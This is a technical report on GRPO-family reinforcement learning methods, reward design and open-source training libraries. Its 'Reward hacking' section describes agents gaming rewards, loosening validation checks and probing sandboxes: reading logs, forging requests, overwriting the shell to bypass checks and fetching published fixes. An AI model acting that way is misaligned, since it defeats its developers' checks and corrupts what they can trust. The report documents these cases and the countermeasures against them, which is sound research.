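In January 2025 DeepSeek combined GRPO with verifiable rewards on a much larger model, the base version of DeepSeek-V3. It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero could earn rewards for passing automatic checks and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models for R1-Zero because it expected the model to find ways to exploit them over a long training run.

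R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its reasoning was hard to read, though, and switched between languages. R1, the model that DeepSeek offered to the public, went through four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable worked solutions.
2. It ran GRPO on maths, coding, science and logic with verifiable rewards, plus a small reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered test scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can follow.
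3. The resulting model wrote many more solutions. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual question answering and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on all of them.
4. A second round of GRPO used verifiable rewards for reasoning and learned reward models for everything else.

DeepSeek trained R1 on preferences mainly in the fourth stage. The version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, and a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also scored the reasoning. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking. Training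 on verifiable rewards could run for much longer, which is a large part of why labs came to rely on them.

### Repairs to the formula

Other labs could not easily repeat DeepSeek's result. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran plain GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, they reached 30% on AIME 2024, against the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. Their DAPO paper (March 2025) traces the gap to several faults in GRPO. After they fixed all of these, the model scored 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. They released the data and the code, which they built on the verl training library.

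Under plain GRPO, the model's answers to a question soon became nearly identical, which left little to compare. The DAPO team attributed this to the upper clipping limit. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, clipping never limits a token whose probability is 0.9, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in a round. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged. After ten rounds at the limit, the rare token would reach about 0.12 instead of 0.06. *AgentMath* (2025), which adopted this change for a model that solves maths problems with software tools, describes such low-probability tokens as critical for complex reasoning. It also followed DAPO in dropping the penalty for drift, so that the model could explore more freely.

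DAPO deals with vanishing advantages by throwing away every group that is all right or all wrong and sampling more questions until the batch is full. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) writes this into the objective as a condition:

$$0 < \text{number of right answers} < G.$$

In the DAPO team's experiments, this filter raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. It was also the last change they added, so it might have helped less on its own. The remaining changes concern length. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a long answer counts for less. DAPO averages over all the group's tokens at once. It also makes the penalty for overlong answers gradual.

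Researchers in Singapore, at Sea AI Lab and two universities, found a further problem with that average. GRPO divides by an answer's length, so it penalizes each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100. Wrong answers can therefore grow longer during training, which may explain part of the increase in length that others had taken for deeper thinking. Their paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), proposes Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation.

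The second removal changes how much each question counts. For a group of eight answers, the advantages are:

| Right answers | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | Dr. GRPO, right | Dr. GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

The absolute values of a question's eight advantages add up to a rough measure of its influence. A question with one right answer out of eight has 66% of the influence of an evenly split one under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO thus gives more weight than Dr. GRPO does to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model, which the Singapore team considered a bias. Using Dr. GRPO, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to score 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight A100 chips. The model's wrong answers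 also stopped growing steadily longer.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) connects these methods by how each handles the standard deviation of rewards within a group. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO omits that division, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero.

Alibaba's Qwen team met a different fault in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. After one update to such a model, about 10% of the experts handling the same answer could change. A token's probability ratio could then jump for reasons that had nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Over long answers the noise built up until training collapsed, sometimes for good. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba published in July 2025, replaces the separate token ratios with one for the whole answer:

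$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, so random jumps up and down mostly cancel. Alibaba reports that GSPO trained these models stably without the workaround that GRPO had needed, and reached higher scores with the same computing power. GSPO also clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, which suggests that much of GRPO's training signal was noise.

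MiniMax objected to what clipping removes. While training MiniMax-M1 in 2025, its developers noticed that words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" soon dropped out of the calculation. Models use these words when they turn back to check their reasoning. They are rare in the base model, so the first update could push their ratios past the limit, after which they contributed nothing further. MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, limits a token's weight but keeps the token. Each one contributes

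$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\big)\,\hat{A}_i\,\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the training software treats the weight as a fixed number. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's performance on AIME 2024 in half the steps.

These comparisons need some caution because each group ran its rivals' methods itself, on a test of 30 problems, and nearly always on Qwen models, which turned out to be an unusual test bed. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a group led from the University of Washington trained a Qwen2.5 maths model with random rewards. The model's score on a 500-problem test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama or for the American OLMo models. The researchers attributed the effect partly to clipping,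 which strengthened habits that Qwen already had. A fix that works on Qwen may therefore do less for a lab with a different base model.

### Which labs use the variants

By 2026 "GRPO" had become a label for a family of methods. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the phone and car maker Xiaomi uses the name for the algorithm behind its September 2026 models. But the formula has no penalty for drift, and Xiaomi discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, citing DAPO. For coding tasks it starts from the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. It also multiplies the log-probability by a fixed weight, as in CISPO, but drops tokens whose ratios fall outside a certain range. The range is initially 0.2 to 5, and Xiaomi adjusts it during training according to how varied the model's output is.

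The scale of training has also changed. Each training step of MiMo-V2.6 used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, totaling about 3 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million and raised its score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6.

Other labs have mostly kept using their own methods, as DeepSeek did with GRPO for V4. Alibaba used GSPO for Qwen3, and MiniMax said it was still using CISPO when it released M2.5 in February 2026. Z.ai instead used GRPO for GLM-5, released the same month, and added IcePop, Ant Group's correction for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them.

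Western developers of open models quickly adopted GRPO and its variants. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a Meta project that used GRPO with a reward for producing code close to the real fix. The resulting model solved 41.0% of a standard set of software problems. For Magistral (June 2025), the French company Mistral removed GRPO's drift penalty, raised the upper clipping limit and filtered out groups whose answers all received the same reward. All three changes had appeared in DAPO three months earlier. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle combined fixes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO in OLMo 3 (November 2025).

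*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by researchers at Meta and several universities, is the most useful outside comparison and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers found that CISPO and GSPO both reached higher final performance than DAPO, and chose CISPO for their recommended recipe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their algorithms in this detail, so outsiders can't tell whether they use any of these methods.

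### Rewards for open-ended answers

An essay can't be checked against an answer key, so Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 judge its own responses, according to the company's July 2025 report on the model. K2 wrote several responses to a prompt, then compared them in pairs against written criteria, or rubrics. Some rubrics covered general qualities, such as clarity and objectivity. Human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of task. A third set banned known tricks for pleasing a judge, including opening with praise for the user's question and explaining why the response is good.

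A model that grades its own answers might reinforce its own flawed preferences. To guard against this, Moonshot kept training the judge on tasks with verifiable answers while K2 was improving, reasoning that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to subjective ones. It may, but skill at marking maths doesn't guarantee skill at judging prose. Moonshot also acknowledged that because the rubrics penalise disclaimers and hedging, they may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

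In 2026 DeepSeek used the same kind of self-grading for V4, and Xiaomi brought rubrics into coding, where developers already had tests. Two programs can pass the same tests even if one is much better written, and a reward based only on the tests would be 1 for both. *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that, for some tasks, studies several attempts in advance and writes rubrics for the solution and for the way of working. The reward is then the test result multiplied by both rubric scores. A program that passes the tests and scores 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72, and one that fails gets 0 regardless of its rubric scores.

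For the remaining coding tasks, a grading model evaluates the whole group during training and moves some of the advantage from weaker passing answers to better ones. In the earlier group of eight with two right answers, each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 when only the mean is subtracted. If the grader gives them quality factors of 1 and 0.5, their advantages become 0.75 and 0.375. Rescaling these to keep the original total of 1.5 gives 1.0 and 0.5, and leaves the wrong answers' advantages unchanged.

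Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of the larger model's run. Xiaomi compared two runs of the smaller model, one with the grader and one without, and found that without it, answers rapidly grew longer and progress became hard to sustain. Under pressure to pass tests, the ungraded model also increasingly hid errors and loosened validation checks. With the grader, the model made smaller code changes that were easier to maintain. For website design, Xiaomi has a model compare the finished pages side by side. Preferences are therefore being used again even in programming, where verifiable rewards had seemed to make them unnecessary. Most of these preferences now come from a model, guided by rubrics that another model may have written.

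### Reward hacking

The main limit on all these methods is that training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a model that cheats successfully during training becomes more likely to cheat again. NIST, the US standards agency, links the recent rise in such cheating to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning for complex work such as programming.

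*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with software tools and found that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both started from the same base model, so the comparison gives some idea of the effect of reinforcement learning. It doesn't isolate that effect, because V3 had also been through some reinforcement learning and R1-Zero had missed the fine-tuning that teaches ordinary good behaviour.

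In September 2026, DeepSeek described the platform it uses to train its agents (Huang, Tang and colleagues, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, 2026). The agents work in isolated virtual computers, or sandboxes, and about 380,000 of these run at once at peak. DeepSeek has used the platform for every model from V3.2 to V4.1. Most of the paper is about speed and memory, but two sections cover agents that misbehaved.

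Some agents looked for answers left inside the sandbox. They read the logs of the program that runs their commands and tried to forge user requests by sending messages directly to that program. They also tried to overwrite the system's command shell to get around checks. After DeepSeek restricted access to files and internal channels, one agent tried a low-level operation that swaps the contents of two files, apparently to read a protected file through an unprotected one. This damaged the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down. Other agents scanned the network for reachable copies of software and installed newer versions of packages that already contained the feature they were supposed to write.

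DeepSeek responded mainly with access controls. Security profiles limit which files and channels an agent can use, even when it has administrator rights inside the sandbox. Network filters allow only the services each task needs. Agents that build environments and agents that train in them use separate accounts, and DeepSeek deletes leftover data before reusing an environment. Huang and colleagues say these measures address only part of the problem.

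The paper gives no rates and its experiments don't test these defences, so it offers no evidence of how well they work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds that the company frequently sees attempts at reward hacking during training. It also says that a run counts as a failure if the agent crashes its environment, which at least removes any reward for crashing it.

Xiaomi trained its MiMo models on coding tasks that ask an agent to fix a bug in an old version of a real program, whose developers have long since published the fix. Early versions of MiMo often looked for that published fix. One agent, asked to repair the testing tool pytest, installed a later release and read the answer there. Xiaomi deleted build logs and cached files, cut off network access and removed all later changes from each project's version history in Git. It then used a "hack agent" to search for remaining loopholes,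 and repeated the cleaning until the agent found none. During training, the grader gave zero reward for any confirmed hack, and the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout.

An outside claim is hard to reconcile with this account. Xiaomi released some of its training tasks for others to use, about 7,000 according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026). *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) states that two thirds of the released environments leaked information through their Git logs. The post doesn't explain how CMLKevin and Sun got the figure, or whether it covers all the tasks or only the coding ones. They were also seeking support for a project to audit such environments, which gives them a reason to stress the problem.

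Both accounts could be true. The released environments may differ from the ones Xiaomi trained on, or may lack some of the cleaning. A leaked answer also gives a model only the opportunity to cheat, and the 2% figure includes only hacks that the grader caught and confirmed. If CMLKevin and Sun are right, though, other developers who train on those tasks without cleaning them would be rewarding their models for looking up the answer.

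Deleting the history may not be enough. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, the company removed the links between its practice projects and GitHub, but later in training, agents tried to restore them or download the history again. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another model for command-line work, describes a combination much like Xiaomi's: cleaned environments, blocking rules drawn from past hacks, and audits that exclude confirmed cheating from the training data. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so large reductions in hacking seem possible.

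### Alignment or capability research?

All of this could reasonably be called capability research. The algorithms' inventors judged them by maths scores, training stability and how much computing power they needed. Xiaomi presents MiMo-V2.6 as a step towards models that improve themselves. About 4% of its training tasks are in cybersecurity, where the model has to write an input that triggers a known flaw in real software. Xiaomi checks that the model has triggered the right flaw and not some other crash, and preventing reward hacking in this way makes the model better at attacking software.

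The case for alignment begins with one of the field's oldest problems, the gap between what a developer rewards and what the developer wants. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack their coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute built on this result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found some of the same effect outside a company's own training system. If the effect is general, a coding exercise that can be hacked is a safety problem even when the exercise itself is harmless.

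Reward hacking may not always lead to more serious misbehaviour. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov deliberately trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and an open model from OpenAI on coding tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on quite different tasks, but neither developed the more serious misbehaviour. Chinese safety specialists still treat reward hacking as part of their field. In October, the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) covered DeepSeek's work on it alongside US-China talks and draft AI laws.

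Chinese labs seem to prioritize capabilities over alignment when assigning staff. CMLKevin and Sun, who say they have spoken to employees, report that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities and see delays as too costly. They estimate that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Labs have a commercial reason to stop reward hacks that make a model worse at its job, but much less reason to look for hacks that don't lower its scores.

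GRPO, like DPO, can serve any aim. It also puts pressure on a model to cheat, and a developer who copies only the algorithm gets no protection against this. The defences against reward hacking are alignment work in a narrow sense, since they help a model do whatever task its developer intended. They are much harder to copy than GRPO, which another lab can implement from a page of formulas. Xiaomi's defences involved repeated rounds of cleaning across thousands of environments, and DeepSeek's depend on its own infrastructure.

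## How training code, tutorials and forums carry methods between developers

Few developers write their own GRPO code from the paper, even though the formulas fit on a page. Most install a training library, a collection of code that includes GRPO and many alternatives, and choose a method by changing a setting. Chinese developers maintain several popular libraries, along with tutorials and chat groups that explain how to use them. People who never read the papers get methods from these sources, sometimes with small changes that the papers don't mention.

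### Four training libraries

LLaMA Factory, which Yaowei Zheng of Beihang University in Beijing started in 2023, lets people adapt a model without programming by filling in a settings file or a browser form. *SWIFT (Scalable lightWeight Infrastructure for Fine-Tuning)*, or ms-swift, from Alibaba's model-sharing platform ModelScope, can train about 1,000 different models. OpenRLHF, a community project released in August 2023, is designed mainly for reinforcement learning across many graphics processors (GPUs). So is verl, which ByteDance's Seed group created and named after Volcano Engine, the company's cloud business.

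| Library | Maintainer | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning methods | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Factory | Zheng and contributors | DPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO | PPO | Preferred and rejected answers; single labelled answers for KTO; prompts for PPO |
| ms-swift | ModelScope (Alibaba) | DPO, KTO, CPO, ORPO, SimPO | PPO, GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, CISPO, REINFORCE++ and others | The same, with correct answers where a reward needs them |
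| OpenRLHF | Open-source community | DPO and two variants | PPO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO, REINFORCE++, FlashREINFORCE and others | Preferred and rejected answers; prompts, with or without correct answers |
| verl | verl-project, begun by ByteDance | A recipe for self-play preference optimization | PPO, GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, Dr. GRPO, REINFORCE++ and others | Prompts, with a reward model or reward function |

Companies with competing models share methods through open-source training code. Alibaba's ms-swift includes ByteDance's DAPO and MiniMax's CISPO, while verl includes Alibaba's GSPO. Both ms-swift and verl now include REINFORCE++, which the OpenRLHF team proposed in December 2024.

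Free libraries can also bring business to their sponsors. The *ms-swift* page in the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models directs users to the ms-swift library for reinforcement learning. By default, the library downloads models from ModelScope, so these downloads aren't counted in Hugging Face's figures.

Low memory requirements also help methods spread. LLaMA Factory estimates that training every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 120 GB of GPU memory. LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, takes about 16 GB. QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen parameters, takes about 6 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and many gaming cards have that much. LLaMA Factory and ms-swift also run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which helps Chinese developers who can't easily buy Nvidia's best chips.

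The introductory exercise for ms-swift trains a small Qwen model to answer with a new name and maker, using 500 questions about its identity and 1,000 ordinary instructions. This takes only ten minutes on one gaming graphics card, so a model's answers about who made it are poor evidence of where it came from.

### How a paper becomes a setting

In ms-swift, the command `swift rlhf --rlhf_type dpo` starts DPO training. Replacing `dpo` with `simpo` or `grpo` starts a different algorithm, as long as the data is in the format that algorithm needs. *RLHF*, a guide from an earlier version of the library's documentation, describes these formats. DPO, ORPO and SimPO need a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. KTO needs only one answer and a label for whether people approve of it. PPO and GRPO need only prompts because the model generates the answers during training, though a GRPO reward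 that measures accuracy also needs the solutions.

Developers can switch training algorithms in seconds, but they may have to collect new data if the new algorithm needs a different data format. A developer can split each DPO pair into one good and one bad answer and train with KTO. Converting KTO data into DPO pairs is harder, because datasets of individually rated answers rarely include two answers to the same prompt.

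KTO's looser format has its own complication, since the two kinds of answer may be unbalanced. The guide passes on a recommendation from the method's inventors:

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{4}{3},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad answers and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are their weights in the loss. With 3,000 good answers, 1,000 bad ones and the default weights of 1, the ratio is 3. Raising the weight of the bad answers to 2.5 brings it down to 1.2. The library leaves this adjustment to the user.

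Default settings can change the method itself. *SimPO* (2024) proposes a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, to counter DPO's bias towards length. It needs no frozen reference model. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. The guide's defaults are $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.8 for the preferred answer and −1.2 for the rejected one. The expression in brackets is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and the loss is about 0.80. The model already favours the right answer, but not by enough.

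By default, the guide's version of SimPO also adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer to make training more stable. In this example, the added loss is 0.8 per token, as large as the SimPO loss. Anyone who wants the published algorithm has to set the added loss's weight to zero.

The guide's defaults for DPO include a similar term, which works against DPO's tendency to let the preferred answer become less likely. The added term may well be an improvement, but defaults vary between libraries and versions, so two labs that both report using DPO may have trained with different losses.

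Documentation also passes on practical experience that a paper may lack. ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm* warns that SimPO performed poorly with LoRA and recommends training all the parameters instead. Doing so for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took four GPUs, each using 56 GB of memory. Someone with a single gaming card can select SimPO but doesn't have enough memory to follow this advice.

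In that tutorial's dataset, each question has a Chinese answer, marked as preferred, and an English one. A developer who runs the tutorial unchanged teaches Llama 3 to reply in Chinese. The DPO example on ms-swift's front page uses the same dataset. Many newcomers therefore first try "human alignment" (ModelScope's term for this kind of training) on a task unrelated to safety.

Training code often splits the method in a reinforcement learning paper into several settings. In OpenRLHF, one setting turns on DAPO's filter, which removes groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, and others add its penalty for overlong answers. Separate settings select Dr. GRPO's way of calculating advantages and apply Ant Group's IcePop correction. ModelScope's *Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO)* describes how Alibaba's method works in ms-swift, where one setting determines whether the probability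 ratio applies to each token or to the whole answer.

This makes it easy to combine parts of rival methods, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2.6. Xiaomi is on verl's list of adopters, but the list doesn't show which models the company trained with the library.

LLaMA Factory and ms-swift both depend on TRL, Hugging Face's training library. The *TRL documentation* gives settings for reproducing the results of particular papers. Its example for R1 follows Open-R1, which tries to reproduce DeepSeek's work on a smaller Qwen model, so developers who start from that example are copying a reproduction rather than the original.

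The user still has to supply the reward. OpenRLHF's template for a reward function returns 0 or 1 at random and includes a note to replace this with a real check. *Spurious Rewards* found that some Qwen models improved at maths even when trained on random rewards, so someone training one on maths might not notice straight away that they had forgotten to replace the template.

### How long the journey takes

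Many additions to the libraries have dates, so we can measure how long a method took to get from a paper into general-purpose software. In the table, this delay starts at the paper's first public version.

| Method | First version of paper | Library and date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29 May 2023 | LLaMA Factory, 11 August 2023 | 74 days |
| KTO | 2 February 2024 | LLaMA Factory, 18 May 2024 | 106 days |
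| GRPO | 5 February 2024 | ms-swift, 12 February 2025 | 373 days |
| ORPO | 12 March 2024 | LLaMA Factory, 31 March 2024 | 19 days |
| SimPO | 23 May 2024 | LLaMA Factory, 26 May 2024 | 3 days |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | August 2025 | ms-swift, 12 August 2025 | At most 11 days |
| FlashREINFORCE | November 2026 | OpenRLHF, September 2026 | About two months early |

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) merges fine-tuning and preference tuning into one stage by adding a penalty that grows as the rejected answer's odds rise relative to those of the preferred one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) adapts a theory of how people weigh gains and losses so that a model can learn from single answers marked good or bad. Dynamic Fine-Tuning changes supervised fine-tuning to reduce the influence of tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

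SimPO was probably quick to add because it uses the same data as DPO and mainly changes the loss. KTO needed a different data format. The delays are also specific to one library, and TRL or the inventors' own code may have offered a method earlier. A changelog date shows when the maintainers announced a feature, not when anyone first used it.

The year-long delay in adding GRPO had less to do with difficulty than with demand. ModelScope already supported PPO, which also has the model write answers during training, and the OpenRLHF team had published an analysis of GRPO in December 2024. *DeepSeekMath* had contained the formula from the start, but many developers wanted it only after it had been used to train a famous model, R1. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and ms-swift added GRPO 23 days later.

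Later in February, LLaMA Factory's maintainers instead announced EasyR1, a separate program for GRPO training built on verl. LLaMA Factory's own table of training methods still doesn't include GRPO.

FlashREINFORCE arrived in code before its paper did, which suggests that its inventors worked closely with OpenRLHF's developers. As *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains, GRPO has to wait until every answer in a group is finished, which is awkward when one agent needs two minutes and another needs an hour. FlashREINFORCE takes one answer to each prompt and compares its reward with the average for the whole batch:

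$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} R_j.$$

The method can give an answer a positive advantage just because the question was easy. Even so, it scored within 0.5 points of a Dr. GRPO-style baseline under otherwise identical conditions. On tasks with software tools, it kept using the tools, while GRPO stopped calling them. OpenRLHF's developers assembled much of the method from settings they already had, so they no longer had to publish a paper before it could spread.

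A short delay doesn't mean that a method is good. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that the best loss of this kind depends on the setting. Libraries make it easy to try several, but a list of algorithms gives little help in choosing among them. The table also omits every method that the libraries never adopted.

### Who uses and builds the software

SourcePulse, a site that tracks code projects, lists about 70,000 GitHub stars for LLaMA Factory and 3,000 for the original DPO code on its page *SimPO by princeton-nlp*. Stars are bookmarks, and many people who star a project never run it, but the difference is large enough to suggest that far more people encounter DPO through a general toolkit like LLaMA Factory than through its inventors' code.

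The front page of ByteDance's verl library lists 32 organisations that have adopted it or contributed to it. They include Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Baidu, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as Microsoft Research, Amazon, Nvidia and SwissAI, the initiative behind Apertus. The list doesn't separate users from contributors, and a large company may be listed because of a single research team.

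In January 2026 the project moved to its own GitHub organisation, verl-project. The move may make ByteDance's rivals more comfortable contributing, but it is little evidence of who makes the decisions, and the front page still ends with a recruitment notice for ByteDance's Seed group. During 2026, developers released related projects for training agents, robots and models that handle images and sound.

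ModelScope has updated ms-swift often. It released version 4.0 in March 2026, and PyPI (2026), the main index of Python software, recorded version 4.1.2 on April 18. By late in the year the library had reached 4.6.1. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) compared 16 open libraries for reinforcement learning and found that their designs had converged. To keep expensive hardware busy, developers now have some GPUs generate answers while others train the model, and send the updated parameters across without stopping either group. Engineering solutions, like algorithms, spread between libraries.

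Ant Group's open-source team measures influence across many projects with OpenRank, which X-lab at East China Normal University designed to rate projects by how developers collaborate on them instead of by stars. Ant Open Source's *Open Source LLM Development 2025* (2025) noted remarkable growth in both verl and OpenRLHF after R1. The team's *Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025), with data from August 2025, again put verl among the fastest-growing projects.

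The second edition covers 114 projects. Ant's team replaced its earlier selection method with a minimum OpenRank score of 50, dropping 60 of the original 135 projects and adding 39. Part of the apparent change between the editions therefore comes from the new selection method.

Among contributions from developers Ant could locate, 37.4% came from the United States and 18.7% from China, with Germany third at 6.5%. For agent software, the US and Chinese shares were much closer, at 24.6% and 21.5%. Ant could locate only 124,351 of more than 360,000 accounts, so these shares leave out roughly two thirds of the developers, as well as work on Chinese sites such as Gitee. The figures are reasonable evidence that China is the second-largest contributor, but its actual share could differ substantially from 18.7%.

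Ant reports that the United States and China *together* made over 60% of contributions to AI infrastructure, which includes training libraries. Chen and Jiang presented the same research for the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, in *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*, but the published transcript greatly overstates China's part by crediting it with the whole 60%. This is probably a transcription error. The transcript calls the category "AI Infrastructure & UI", a name that Ant doesn't use, and "U.S. and Chinese developers" could easily have turned into "UI: Chinese developers".

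### Tutorials, chat groups and meetups

Chinese developers can learn to use the libraries without reading English. ModelScope publishes its documentation in Chinese and English, and the Chinese pages explain methods from MiniMax, ByteDance and others as well as Alibaba's. verl's maintainers link to a programming guide in Chinese, practical advice on GRPO training and a close reading of the paper behind the library. Forum posts can also influence the software as well as explain it, since OpenRLHF's comparison of algorithms cites an article on Zhihu, the Chinese question-and-answer site.

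LLaMA Factory and ms-swift also have WeChat groups. LLaMA Factory runs several, including one for users of Huawei's chips and others for the sites that offer its courses and online training. Outsiders can't search these chats, so a method could become popular there months before it appeared anywhere public, and nobody could count how often members discussed safety.

The tutorials give a better idea of what people want to build. LLaMA Factory's site links to nine in Chinese, covering medical diagnosis, mental health, driving, news classification, tourism, role-playing and ready-made training platforms. One title mentions reinforcement learning, and none mentions safety, refusals or hallucination. The tutorials on medicine and mental health, where a false answer would matter a great deal, might still cover these subjects in the text. But the list suggests that many users come to the library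 to adapt a model to a job, with supervised fine-tuning as the obvious tool.

Maintainers' warnings and release notes show what tends to go wrong. The verl developers tell users to avoid one series of vLLM releases because its bugs can exhaust a GPU's memory. ModelScope's *Releases* list a fix for another memory failure and a change that avoids copying model parameters unnecessarily. LLaMA Factory suggests ModelScope to people who have trouble downloading from Hugging Face. OpenRLHF's developers say that generating answers takes 80% of training time, which helps explain why so much of the advice is about speed.

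Library notes cover faults in the code, but a model's behaviour depends largely on the data and rewards the user supplies. A developer whose model starts refusing harmless questions is more likely to change the data than to report a bug. Developers may therefore care about hallucination and refusals even if the notes don't mention them.

Developers also share these methods in person, often across borders. verl's developers presented the library at a vLLM meetup in Beijing in 2025, and later at PyTorch and Nvidia conferences. On January 10, 2026, Volcano Engine and Nvidia hosted a verl meetup in Shanghai and published the slides. American companies and researchers also write guides to verl. Its page links to posts about running it on AMD chips and Amazon's cloud, and to joint work by the SGLang developers, OpenBMB and Tsinghua University on training over multi-turn conversations. Developers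 outside China can therefore learn the methods without following Chinese forums.

### Where safety fits in

Three years after Peking University researchers published Safe RLHF, none of the four libraries lists it among its training methods, whereas SimPO became a listed option in three days. The university's team released its own code for Safe RLHF, so developers can use the method, but they have to find it themselves.

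Data formats are part of the obstacle, because a pair of preferred and rejected answers records one ranking, but Safe RLHF requires two rankings and safety labels. A developer could train two reward models in OpenRLHF and combine their scores in a custom function, but would still have to write the code that adjusts the weight on safety during training.

Training code can still spread safety data. OpenRLHF's example command for training a reward model uses a dataset whose name ends in "safe_pku", which suggests that it contains Peking University's safety comparisons. If so, anyone who runs the example is training partly on Chinese researchers' judgements about harm, perhaps without realising it. This is a weaker form of adoption than using Safe RLHF, because the reward model combines those judgements with other preferences in a single score.

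The projects that people build with the libraries show the same pattern. verl's page lists and briefly describes more than 70, which train models to reason, search, write code, operate computers and control robots. No description mentions safety, refusals or hallucination. Developers add their own projects to the list, so it isn't a fair sample, and several projects involve more reliable rewards, which can also make a model safer. Still, most of these developers clearly don't come to verl for safety work.

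CMLKevin and Sun run what they call one of China's largest AI safety communities, and their courses often attract employees of AI labs. They now want to place staff alongside the labs' safety teams to find and fix training tasks that reward cheating, and to publish regular reports on the faults. This work could spread defences against reward hacking from one company to another.

Their estimate of five to ten alignment staff at each main Chinese company is only an impression. They qualify it with "afaik" (as far as I know), describe no method and don't name the companies. The number would surely be higher under the broad meaning of alignment, which includes everybody who builds reward models or collects preference data. The estimate is still worth knowing because they have contact with lab employees.

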